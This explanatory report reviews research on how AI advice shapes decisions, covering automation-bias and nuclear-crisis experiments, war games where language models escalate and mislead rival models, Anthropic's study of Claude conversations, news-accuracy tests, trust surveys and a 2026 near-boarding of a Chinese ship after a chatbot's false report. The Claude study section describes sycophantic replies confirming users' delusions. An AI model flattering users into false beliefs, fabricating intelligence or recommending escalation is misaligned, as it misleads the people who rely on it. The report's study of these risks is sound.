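People who expect AI persuasion to have large effects point out that AI is cheap and can hold millions of conversations at once. In the contest with human experts, AI raised more than three times as much additional money for the charity Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. The fear that AI will tailor its arguments to each person has less support, since personalisation added little to persuasion in the 2025 study. A small model that anyone can download and train may be a greater concern, because its user can avoid large companies' safeguards.

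Sceptics reply that the effects fade and that few people would sit through the conversations unpaid. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the expert contest five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Voters also hear from rival campaigns, newspapers and friends, whereas participants in most experiments heard from one persuader for a few minutes.

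The hospital figures show how much the overall effect depends on the number of people who use the chatbot. The effect was 27 points among the 17% who used it, but 4.6 points among everyone offered it. If only 1% had used it and responded in the same way, the overall effect would have been 0.27 points.

The sceptics seem to have the better argument about political campaigns, because a campaign must first persuade people to talk to its chatbot. Their argument is weaker when the slanted assistant is one people already consult. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI reports that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. Competing sources would help only if people consulted them before acting.

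### An adviser to a few powerful people

None of these studies sampled ministers, generals or chief executives. Two of the sceptics' main objections, that people pay little attention to persuasive messages and that the effects fade, hardly apply to such leaders. An official who asks an assistant for a briefing is already paying attention, and an effect that fades within months can still influence a decision due within days.

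Powerful people have some protection because they often know the subject and have advisers who disagree with one another. But knowledge gave only modest protection in the expert contest, where the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed participants and 5.4 among better informed ones. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, while frequent users were harder to persuade. A sceptical colleague may help more, since in the hospital the chatbot had little effect on treatment when the physician strongly emphasised professional authority.

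Average effects are also a poor guide to how any one person will respond. If an assistant had a 5% chance of changing each decision, it would change about 50,000 decisions among a million people. If it advised a single minister, it would usually not change the minister's decision, but in the 5% of cases where it did, it could change a whole country's policy.

Most of these experiments test what happens when a model is told to persuade people, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a ministry's assistant would be to try without being told to. The hospital chatbot had no such instruction, but its slant still affected treatment. An assistant that always warned about the cost of holding grain but seldom about the risk of running short could influence an export decision in the same way.

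## War games and experiments on military decisions

A false premise could do more damage in a decision about the use of force than in almost any other decision. Researchers can't wait for real mistakes to study, so they use experiments and war games. Some researchers give people advice from an AI and record whether they follow it. Others have language models play national leaders, which shows what a model might recommend but not whether a commander would act on it.

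### Identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked roughly 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person played ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

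People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The figure was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this is because a little knowledge gives people confidence in AI without showing them its limits. The evidence for people with the most background is limited, since only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

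The curve includes changes made after both right and wrong advice, so it measures reliance in general rather than over-reliance. People also got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was often reasonable.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft by eye, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%. (The paper's lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, include rounds in which the AI was right.) The cadets paid more attention to how thoroughly tested the adviser was than to whether it was an AI.

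Their training may explain the difference, but the study's design can't establish this, and the public had answered three years earlier. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task hasn't changed since then and that public knowledge of AI has probably not grown enough to matter. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure seems to include rounds in which people sensibly kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it, because the number of rounds analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

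Military accidents have involved both errors by automated systems and people rejecting correct information from them. In 2003, errors in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

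### Soldiers who distrust the system

A larger military experiment, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" among 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with two colleagues, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

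This is good evidence that soldiers don't simply approve whatever a machine suggests. But the experiment only compared two sources of advice, so although participants trusted the AI less than an officer, they may still have trusted it too much or too little. More detail made them more willing to accept the AI's recommendations, which helps only if the recommendations are right. When CORA gave dermatologists a wrong answer, the supporting passages it showed them seem to have made them more willing to accept it too.

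The number of decisions may matter too. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human team finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system produces 50 a day. Officers who had to review 50 targets a day would probably examine each one less carefully than participants in an experiment would.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a study in Australia by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, found no detectable effect of AI advice in either direction. The 81 officer cadets in the study each watched 12 video clips in which a stranger approached friendly troops. They controlled a simulated gun and had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels, either right or wrong, that imitated those of object-recognition software.

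Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on what they could see for themselves. With a sample of 81, the study could also have missed a modest effect. Their explanation is still plausible, because a wrong label is easy to dismiss when the object is visible on the screen. But an officer who has to interpret dozens of warning signals cannot see the enemy's missiles directly.

### A false warning of nuclear attack

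The most direct test of AI advice in a nuclear crisis comes from an undergraduate thesis, which Tao summarises in *AI-nuclear integration*. In the experiment, 113 people faced a situation like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computerised warning of an American missile attack was false.

Each participant went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each one they had 105 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack, and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

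Two of the three groups also received risk assessments that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data, but Tao had written them to suit the experiment. One group's assessments were reasonable in all four early crises. The other group received one that was absurdly high for a plainly low-risk crisis.

In the fifth crisis the indicators again looked fairly harmless, but the AI gave a 67% chance of attack and recommended a first strike.

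| Group | AI advice in the first four crises | Launched a first strike in the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 8.8% |
| Reliable AI | Reasonable every time | 31.4% |
| AI with an earlier failure | Clearly wrong once | 9.1% |

The AI's warning more than tripled the launch rate among people who had only seen it do well, from 3 of 34 people without AI (9%) to 11 of 35 with it (31%). Because the groups were small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 41 percentage points.

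The false warning also raised people's own estimates of the danger, even though they could read every indicator it was based on. Across the crises, those estimates correctly predicted about 89% of launch decisions. Belief and action therefore seem more closely linked here than in the petition experiments.

These results don't necessarily contradict the Israeli ones. Tao compared AI advice with no advice, while the Israeli study compared it with advice from an officer. Someone can trust an AI less than an officer and still be much more likely to strike after its warning than without it. No group in Tao's study received a warning from a human analyst, and Tao acknowledges that one might have had the same effect.

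The experiment had other weaknesses. About two-thirds of participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and only one crisis contained the false warning. Real leaders may also be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But they would be under far more stress, and a real system might process thousands of indicators that nobody could read in time. Leaders might also have seen their system perform well for years, whereas four crises were enough for some of Tao's participants to trust theirs.

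A single earlier failure brought the launch rate back almost to where it was without AI. This suggests that military training should include such failures, but the failure had happened at most four crises before, so nobody knows how long its effect would last.

Tao also put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the same crises, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither launched in the fifth crisis. With the previously reliable adviser, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 cited the early-warning data as its reason and didn't mention the AI's advice. A commander who read that explanation might think a second system had confirmed the first, when it had only repeated the warning. Tao therefore recommends running different systems in parallel without letting one read another's output.

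Other crisis games involve AI but do not test this question. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised games in 2023 whose players had at least ten years of national security experience, but the organisers varied what players knew about a rival's AI. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), NATO defence attachés faced a Russian team run by an AI, so the AI was their opponent rather than their adviser. Pogrebna and Paul's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making* comes closer, describing a workshop trial of a prototype simulation that includes AI-assisted inputs.

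### Experts and models in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared the choices of people and language models, with neither advising the other. They divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams and gave them a fictional confrontation between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Each team advised the president on rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team had to plan a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, each simulating whole teams in 80 games per set-up.

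The models and the experts chose about half of the 21 possible actions at similar rates. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models were less like the experts by this measure. Among teams that chose de-escalatory actions in the first move, 65% of expert teams chose aggressive ones in the second, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-4o. The uncertainty ranges for the experts and GPT-4 overlap, so the difference between those two may be due to chance.

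Adding the president's orders to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, even though the orders included avoiding an escalating crisis. The orders also put protecting American lives first, which may explain the result. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to any model's choices. The simulated advisers also hardly ever disagreed with one another, so a commander who asked one of these models to simulate a debate would get little independent criticism.

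Lamparth and colleagues conclude that policymakers should be cautious about following AI-based strategy recommendations. Their results justify that caution, but the study can't show how many of the recommendations the experts would have accepted, because the experts never saw them.

### Models on both sides

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues let language models run eight imaginary nations. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the simulated crises lasted 14 days, and the models could choose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to war. All five models escalated, and some used nuclear weapons. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that arms races began even from a neutral start. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* reports that the most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one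 not trained on human feedback, so such training may have helped.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate game with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the model that had made the choice was told.

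The table shows the percentage of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached each level, so 7% is one appearance.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 95% figure in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) includes alerts and posturing, so it is not the rate at which models used nuclear weapons. Three simulated crises ended in all-out war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and in the other two, simulated accidents escalated lesser nuclear actions that GPT-5.2 had chosen. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing badly.

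The models' forecasts are the results most relevant to false premises, because an assistant might well put a forecast in a briefing. In one 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11, wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve might be cracking, and predicted a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened strategic strikes and won. The models often noticed signs of danger and still forecast restraint. They also misled each other about their intentions, but the game allowed this, so it doesn't show that a model would deceive a commander it was advising.

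### From a recommendation to an order

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) calls it a category error to treat games between models as war games, because war games exist to study how people think. It accepts that games between models can help researchers understand the models. Payne similarly describes the study mainly as "machine psychology" and argues that simulations are useful for strategy only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. The study had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have escalated less in the same game.

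Critics also point out that a model's answers depend on the prompt. Payne's game gave the models reasons to escalate, including leaders who were inclined to take risks and, in some scenarios, a warning that the opportunity might not return. Lamparth and colleagues tested several changes to their instructions. Leaving out the president's orders changed some choices, but reminding GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were only role-playing did not. Prompts would also vary in real use, and an anxious general might write one that encourages escalation.

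Another objection is that neither models nor human volunteers face consequences for starting or losing a simulated war, so the exact rates are unreliable for both. This objection applies more strongly to the human results, because a real commander would fear the consequences, while a model giving advice in a real crisis would still face none.

Developers have since replaced all the models in these games. Payne's newer models still escalated, as those tested by Rivera and colleagues did in 2024, but the games differed too much to show a trend. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) objects to "alarmist views", arguing that people decide how to design, train and deploy these models. That is a good reason to think developers can change this behaviour, but it is not evidence that they have.

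Estimating the danger requires both the rate of wrong recommendations and the effect of each on the person who decides. Suppose, hypothetically, that an assistant wrongly recommended a first strike in 1% of crises. If each such recommendation raised the chance of a strike by 23 percentage points, as in Tao's experiment, the assistant would cause about two extra strikes per thousand crises. Nobody has measured how often a real advisory system wrongly recommends a first strike, and the 23-point estimate comes from a few dozen volunteers.

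The two numbers may also be connected. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances. In games with a deadline, it used them every time. Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. He argues that time pressure is the likelier cause because each model behaved fairly consistently across scenarios. A general staff that had used such a model only without deadlines would have seen mostly restraint, and might therefore trust its advice under a deadline. Tao's participants were most likely to follow a false warning when the adviser had never failed them before.

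## Usage records and surveys of trust in assistants

Records of real conversations give a better idea than experiments of how often assistants mislead people in ordinary use, because in an experiment the researchers decide how often the advice is wrong. Surveys show how much people say they trust and check the answers. Neither source usually shows what people did after they closed the chat.

### False beliefs in conversations with Claude

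Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", which they define as a conversation making someone's beliefs less accurate, leading them to value judgements that aren't really their own, or leading them to act against their values. Of the three, the effect on beliefs, which they call reality distortion, is the closest to a false premise.

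Language models read the conversations instead of people, to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. Reality distortion is mild if, for example, Claude leaves a mistaken statistic uncorrected, moderate if it supports a questionable belief, and severe if it confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. The ratings describe a conversation's potential to mislead, since a transcript seldom shows what the user came to believe.

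Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in at least 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 3% of those about law and government, and almost none of those about software development.

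Sycophancy was the most common cause of reality distortion, and outright fabrication was rare. The beliefs at risk were most often about what other people thought or felt. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that colleagues, relatives or government agencies were spying on them and asked Claude whether they themselves were crazy. Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the users returned with larger theories. In another group, Claude agreed with users who believed they were prophets or divine beings.

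The method may exaggerate the difference between sycophancy and fabrication. Opus could detect flattery from the transcript alone, but it couldn't have determined that a grain reserve would last twelve days unless the user had put the regional reports into the chat. It might also have made the same factual error as the model it was judging, and would then have missed that error.

Opus also checked for signs that users had adopted a false belief, such as saying "you've opened my eyes" or reporting that they had acted on the belief. These signs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, which is about a tenth of the number of conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion. Some users seemed to have ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most kept the false belief. In another 0.018% of conversations, users had acted in ways that seemed to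 conflict with their values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

These figures are the closest the study comes to measuring the fourth link of the chain, where people act on a falsehood. Sharma and colleagues think they are probably too low, because they looked at each conversation separately and would have missed anyone who acted but never mentioned it to Claude. But the figures could also be too high if Opus, the classifier, rated moderate conversations as severe. It came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. Moderate reality distortion was about five times as common as severe, so if Opus had wrongly moved one in ten moderate conversations up a level, those conversations would make up more than half of the ones it rated severe.

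The study's vivid examples also call for some caution, because they come from summaries that Claude wrote of groups of similar conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that such summaries sometimes give the worst interpretation of conversations, partly because the tool's instructions encourage clear descriptions of harmful behaviour. The study's rates don't depend on the summaries.

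### Changes over time and users' ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, particularly after May 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs that users had adopted or acted on a distortion also increased in the summer of 2025, then declined towards the end of the year.

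The increase came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, so the new models can't be the whole explanation. A shift toward more personal topics can't fully explain it either, because the rates also rose within those topics. But people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and what they choose to rate may have changed. For example, as models made fewer obvious mistakes, users would have had fewer to report, and emotional conversations would have made up more of the sample. People may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one model generation to the next, which makes it more plausible that a change in users is part of the explanation.

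Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to the average conversation. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief. This is to be expected, because people who believe a falsehood don't know that something went wrong, unlike people who regret sending a message. Ratings are therefore a poor way to detect false premises, and rewarding a model for high ratings can make the problem worse, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

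Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model they had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, then used the reward model to select the best answer to each prompt. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the answers overall. The reward model therefore neither favoured disempowering answers, as users' ratings seem to, nor discouraged them.

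### From a rate to a number of people

Assuming a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, Sharma and colleagues estimate that about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion. They call the assumption conservative, because ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025. For a service with a billion users, the result depends on how often the average person starts a conversation:

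| Average use | Conversations a day | With severe potential for reality distortion | With signs that the user adopted a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 1 billion | 760,000 | 480,000 |
| Once a week | 143 million | 109,000 | 69,000 |
| Once a month | 33 million | 25,000 | 16,000 |

Even these wide ranges are only a rough guide. They count conversations, not people, and one troubled person may have many. About 40% of the Claude conversations involved software development, where the rates are very low, so a service that people use more for personal questions could have higher rates. Rates could also be higher or lower with a different model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled about 60% of the sampled conversations, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

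Many people can also be misled without causing a single large-scale harm. If 100,000 people each believe something false about a partner or an employer, many of them may suffer, but their mistakes don't combine the way identical tax errors by two million firms would. The study would probably have missed the tax error, because a wrong rule that Claude states calmly and the user accepts looks like any other helpful answer. The sample also came only from consumer accounts, and a ministry would probably have an organisational one. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often officials act on false summaries.

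### Consequential work

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic (2026) let three outside institutions study its usage data without seeing the conversations. One of them, Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, analyzed data from roughly 250,000 Claude.ai conversations from April and May. In over half, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. This was most common when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions.

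People stayed in charge of the work in almost three out of four conversations with Claude, and they reworked its text more often than they copied it. This is some evidence that people don't hand over their decisions completely, but people can edit text without checking its facts. The official in the grain case, for example, could have rewritten every sentence of the summary and still kept the figure of twelve weeks.

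The Stanford figures also depend on what Claude classified as consequential. Anthropic says that its tool is sensitive to the wording of researchers' questions, and that mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations.

Sharma and colleagues describe a 2025 study of ChatGPT by Phang and colleagues that used a similar approach and added a randomised trial. That study dealt with emotional well-being, so its results can't be compared with the rates for Claude. Sharma and colleagues also cite a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues, which comes closer to measuring what people do with an assistant's advice. According to its title, people readily follow personal advice from AI, but the advice doesn't improve their well-being.

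### Accuracy of answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested how accurately assistants answer questions about the news. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions in 14 languages. Journalists then judged almost 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated opinion from fact.

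According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%. The accuracy figure is the most relevant to false premises, because a poorly sourced answer can still be true.

Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing, and this raised the overall figure. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three had significant problems in about 35% of theirs on average.

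The EBU reports some improvement since an earlier BBC study, although the two studies' results aren't directly comparable. Later evidence is limited. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes a Polish replication, presented in January 2026, with similar results. The EBU was still citing its 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Full Fact's more recent British test had more mixed results, but it used only 22 questions and a different scoring system.

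Developers have updated their assistants since the EBU test, so the 20% figure may be too high for current versions. The journalists who judged the answers also worked for organisations that compete with assistants for an audience, which could have made them stricter. The test examined only the answers, not whether readers believed the errors or acted on them.

More people are getting news from AI assistants. The Reuters Institute's annual survey found that 7% of online news consumers did so in 2025, and 15% of those under 25. Advanced Television reports that the overall figure reached 10% in 2026, while trust in news fell to 37%, its lowest since 2015. These surveys probably leave out many people who read AI answers without choosing to use an assistant. Markowska cites expert estimates that Google may already answer about 20% of searches with AI-generated text, and nearly half on some topics.

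### What people say about trust and checking

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the news site TechInformed. Of the respondents, 54% were wary about trusting AI, but 66% used it regularly. UNLEASH (2025) reports that trust had fallen from 63% to 56% since the 2022 survey, and the share of people worried about AI had risen from 49% to 62%.

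If 54% of people are wary of AI and 66% use it regularly, at least 20% must do both, but this group need not be a majority, because the other wary people could be those who seldom use AI. Comparing countries suggests that distrust may reduce use without preventing it. In advanced economies, 39% of people trust AI and 58% use it regularly, compared with 57% and 80% in emerging economies.

In the survey's best-known finding about checking, 66% of employees who use AI have relied on its output at work without evaluating it. 24% said they rarely do this, 42% do it at least sometimes, and the remaining 34% said they never do. 56% have made mistakes at work because of AI, though for 25% this was rare. On average, only about half of employees regularly engage critically with AI, for example by verifying its output or considering its limitations.

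Even the 42% figure doesn't measure over-reliance. Someone who asks an assistant to shorten an email may have no reason to check a fact, and the survey didn't record whether the unchecked output was wrong or whether anything important depended on it. But people tend to underreport embarrassing behaviour, and Gillespie and colleagues suspect that careless use is more common than their figures indicate, even though the survey was anonymous.

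### Why people use AI that they distrust

This is partly because "trust" covers several attitudes. Gillespie and colleagues found that people were more sceptical about AI's safety, security and effects on society than about its ability to produce useful output. Someone can worry about what AI will do to jobs and still believe its summary of a report, in which case their distrust would not protect them from a false figure in that summary.

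People may also feel they have little choice but to use AI. Almost half of employees worried they would be left behind if they didn't use it at work. Those who felt more strain at work also tended to use it more carelessly (a correlation of 0.31), although this doesn't show that strain was the cause. An official with forty reports to read by Friday might doubt an assistant and still find no practical alternative to using it.

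Checking also takes time, and most mistakes in everyday answers do little harm. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) notes that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Skipping the links is reasonable for a recipe or a film recommendation. The danger is that people may also skip them for a question about tax or medicine, where the answer looks much the same.

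Attitudes and behaviour seem to match more closely among people who already use an assistant heavily. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report linked survey answers to usage records and found that people whose use of Claude was most automated were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their own work. They may delegate because they are optimistic, or have become optimistic because delegating worked well. Optimism about pay and job security is also different from confidence that an answer is correct.

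These results mean that a staff survey would be a poor substitute for a ministry's record of checks. Employees could honestly say they were wary of AI even if they had not telephoned the warehouse to check.

### Loss of skill

People who stop practising a task may also lose the ability to notice when a machine gets it wrong. In the Melbourne survey, 49% of employees at least sometimes relied on AI for a task instead of learning to do it, and 43% at least sometimes felt they couldn't complete their work without it. Almost half at least sometimes used AI instead of working with other people, which could remove another chance to catch an error. The survey didn't measure whether anyone's skills had declined.

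The best-known evidence that people's skills can decline after they start using AI comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Four centres in Poland had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

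A before-and-after comparison can't establish that the software caused the decline. The patients may have differed between the two periods. For example, if doctors had begun to reserve the software for patients they thought were more likely to have growths, the remaining patients would have had fewer growths, and the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors were as skilled as before. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found a decline, but they didn't assign patients at random. A seasonal change or an existing trend could also have contributed.

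A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software, and measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
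| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was that inexperienced doctors improved while using the software. But the trial didn't rule out a loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, which overlaps with the Polish result. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining practice during the trial, which could have hidden a decline. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations after the software was removed, and the trial had no comparison group that never used it.

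The two studies leave it uncertain whether a few months of AI use makes doctors worse at working without it. They provide even less evidence about officials who rely on an assistant to read reports, because the doctors still watched the screen during every examination, while an official who reads only summaries gets no practice reading the reports.

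## Two military cases from 2026

Surveys and chat records seldom show what people did with a false answer. Two cases from the US-Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, show more of what happened. In both cases, American forces acted on false information while using AI. In one, they prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that contained a chatbot's mistake, then called off the operation. In the other, they fired missiles at a school that a military database listed as an enemy facility. Most of the public information about both cases comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

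### The Pentagon's push to adopt AI

By the time the war began, the US Defense Department was trying to give as many of its staff as possible access to AI. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* describes GenAI.mil, a platform that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth introduced for military staff to research subjects, format documents and analyse images. In January 2026 Hegseth followed it with an "AI Acceleration Strategy". The memo announcing the strategy promised leading AI models to all three million civilian and military personnel, at every level of classification, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*.

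TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil within five months and sent it tens of millions of prompts. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models to develop autonomous weapons, and the government briefly banned the company. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists other suppliers that made agreements with the department in 2026, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon.

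US officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under inconsistent instructions. According to Ynetnews, no single set of rules defines how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in an operation. The Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026) quotes Admiral Frank Bradley as saying that troops "have to be very careful" about how they employ AI, though he was talking about lethal force rather than written reports.

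### The report about a Chinese ship

CNN made the story public on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). It began in the spring, when US Special Operations Command Pacific had intelligence about the manifest (cargo list) of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly reported that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

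The report circulated across the military. Commanders treated it like any other and began preparing to intercept the ship. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that all four of CNN's sources described these preparations, and two said armed personnel were getting ready to board. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they cancelled the operation. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued its voyage.

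| What happened | Link in the chain | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components | 1. A false statement | Which tool it was, and what the ship was carrying |
| The analyst accepted the answer | 2. Belief | Whether the analyst checked it or had any doubts |
| The analyst used AI to format a standard report and sent it out | 3. Passing on | Whether anyone reviewed the report first |
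| Commanders believed the report and prepared to board the ship | 2 and 4. Belief and action | Whether they had any other evidence |
| Officials found the mistake and cancelled the operation | 5. The error is caught | What prompted them to look |

The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. The analyst knew that the claim came from a chatbot, but the commanders had a document in a format they were used to trusting, much as the minister in the grain case had a summary with the ministry's crest on it. Officials discovered AI's part in the report only when they looked closely, so the document presumably didn't make it obvious. The Israeli soldiers in Shereshevsky's experiment were warier of an AI than of a human intelligence officer, but such wariness can't help people who don't know that AI was involved.

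Accounts of the CNN story differ on who brought the open and secret material together. Ynetnews reports that the chatbot combined it, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst fed both kinds into the chatbot. The difference affects who could have noticed the error. A chatbot that searched classified databases by itself might have used records the analyst never saw, but an analyst who supplied all the material could have checked the answer against it.

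CNN could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may matter less for its reliability than it seems to, because the government's tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, according to a former senior official who spoke to CNN.

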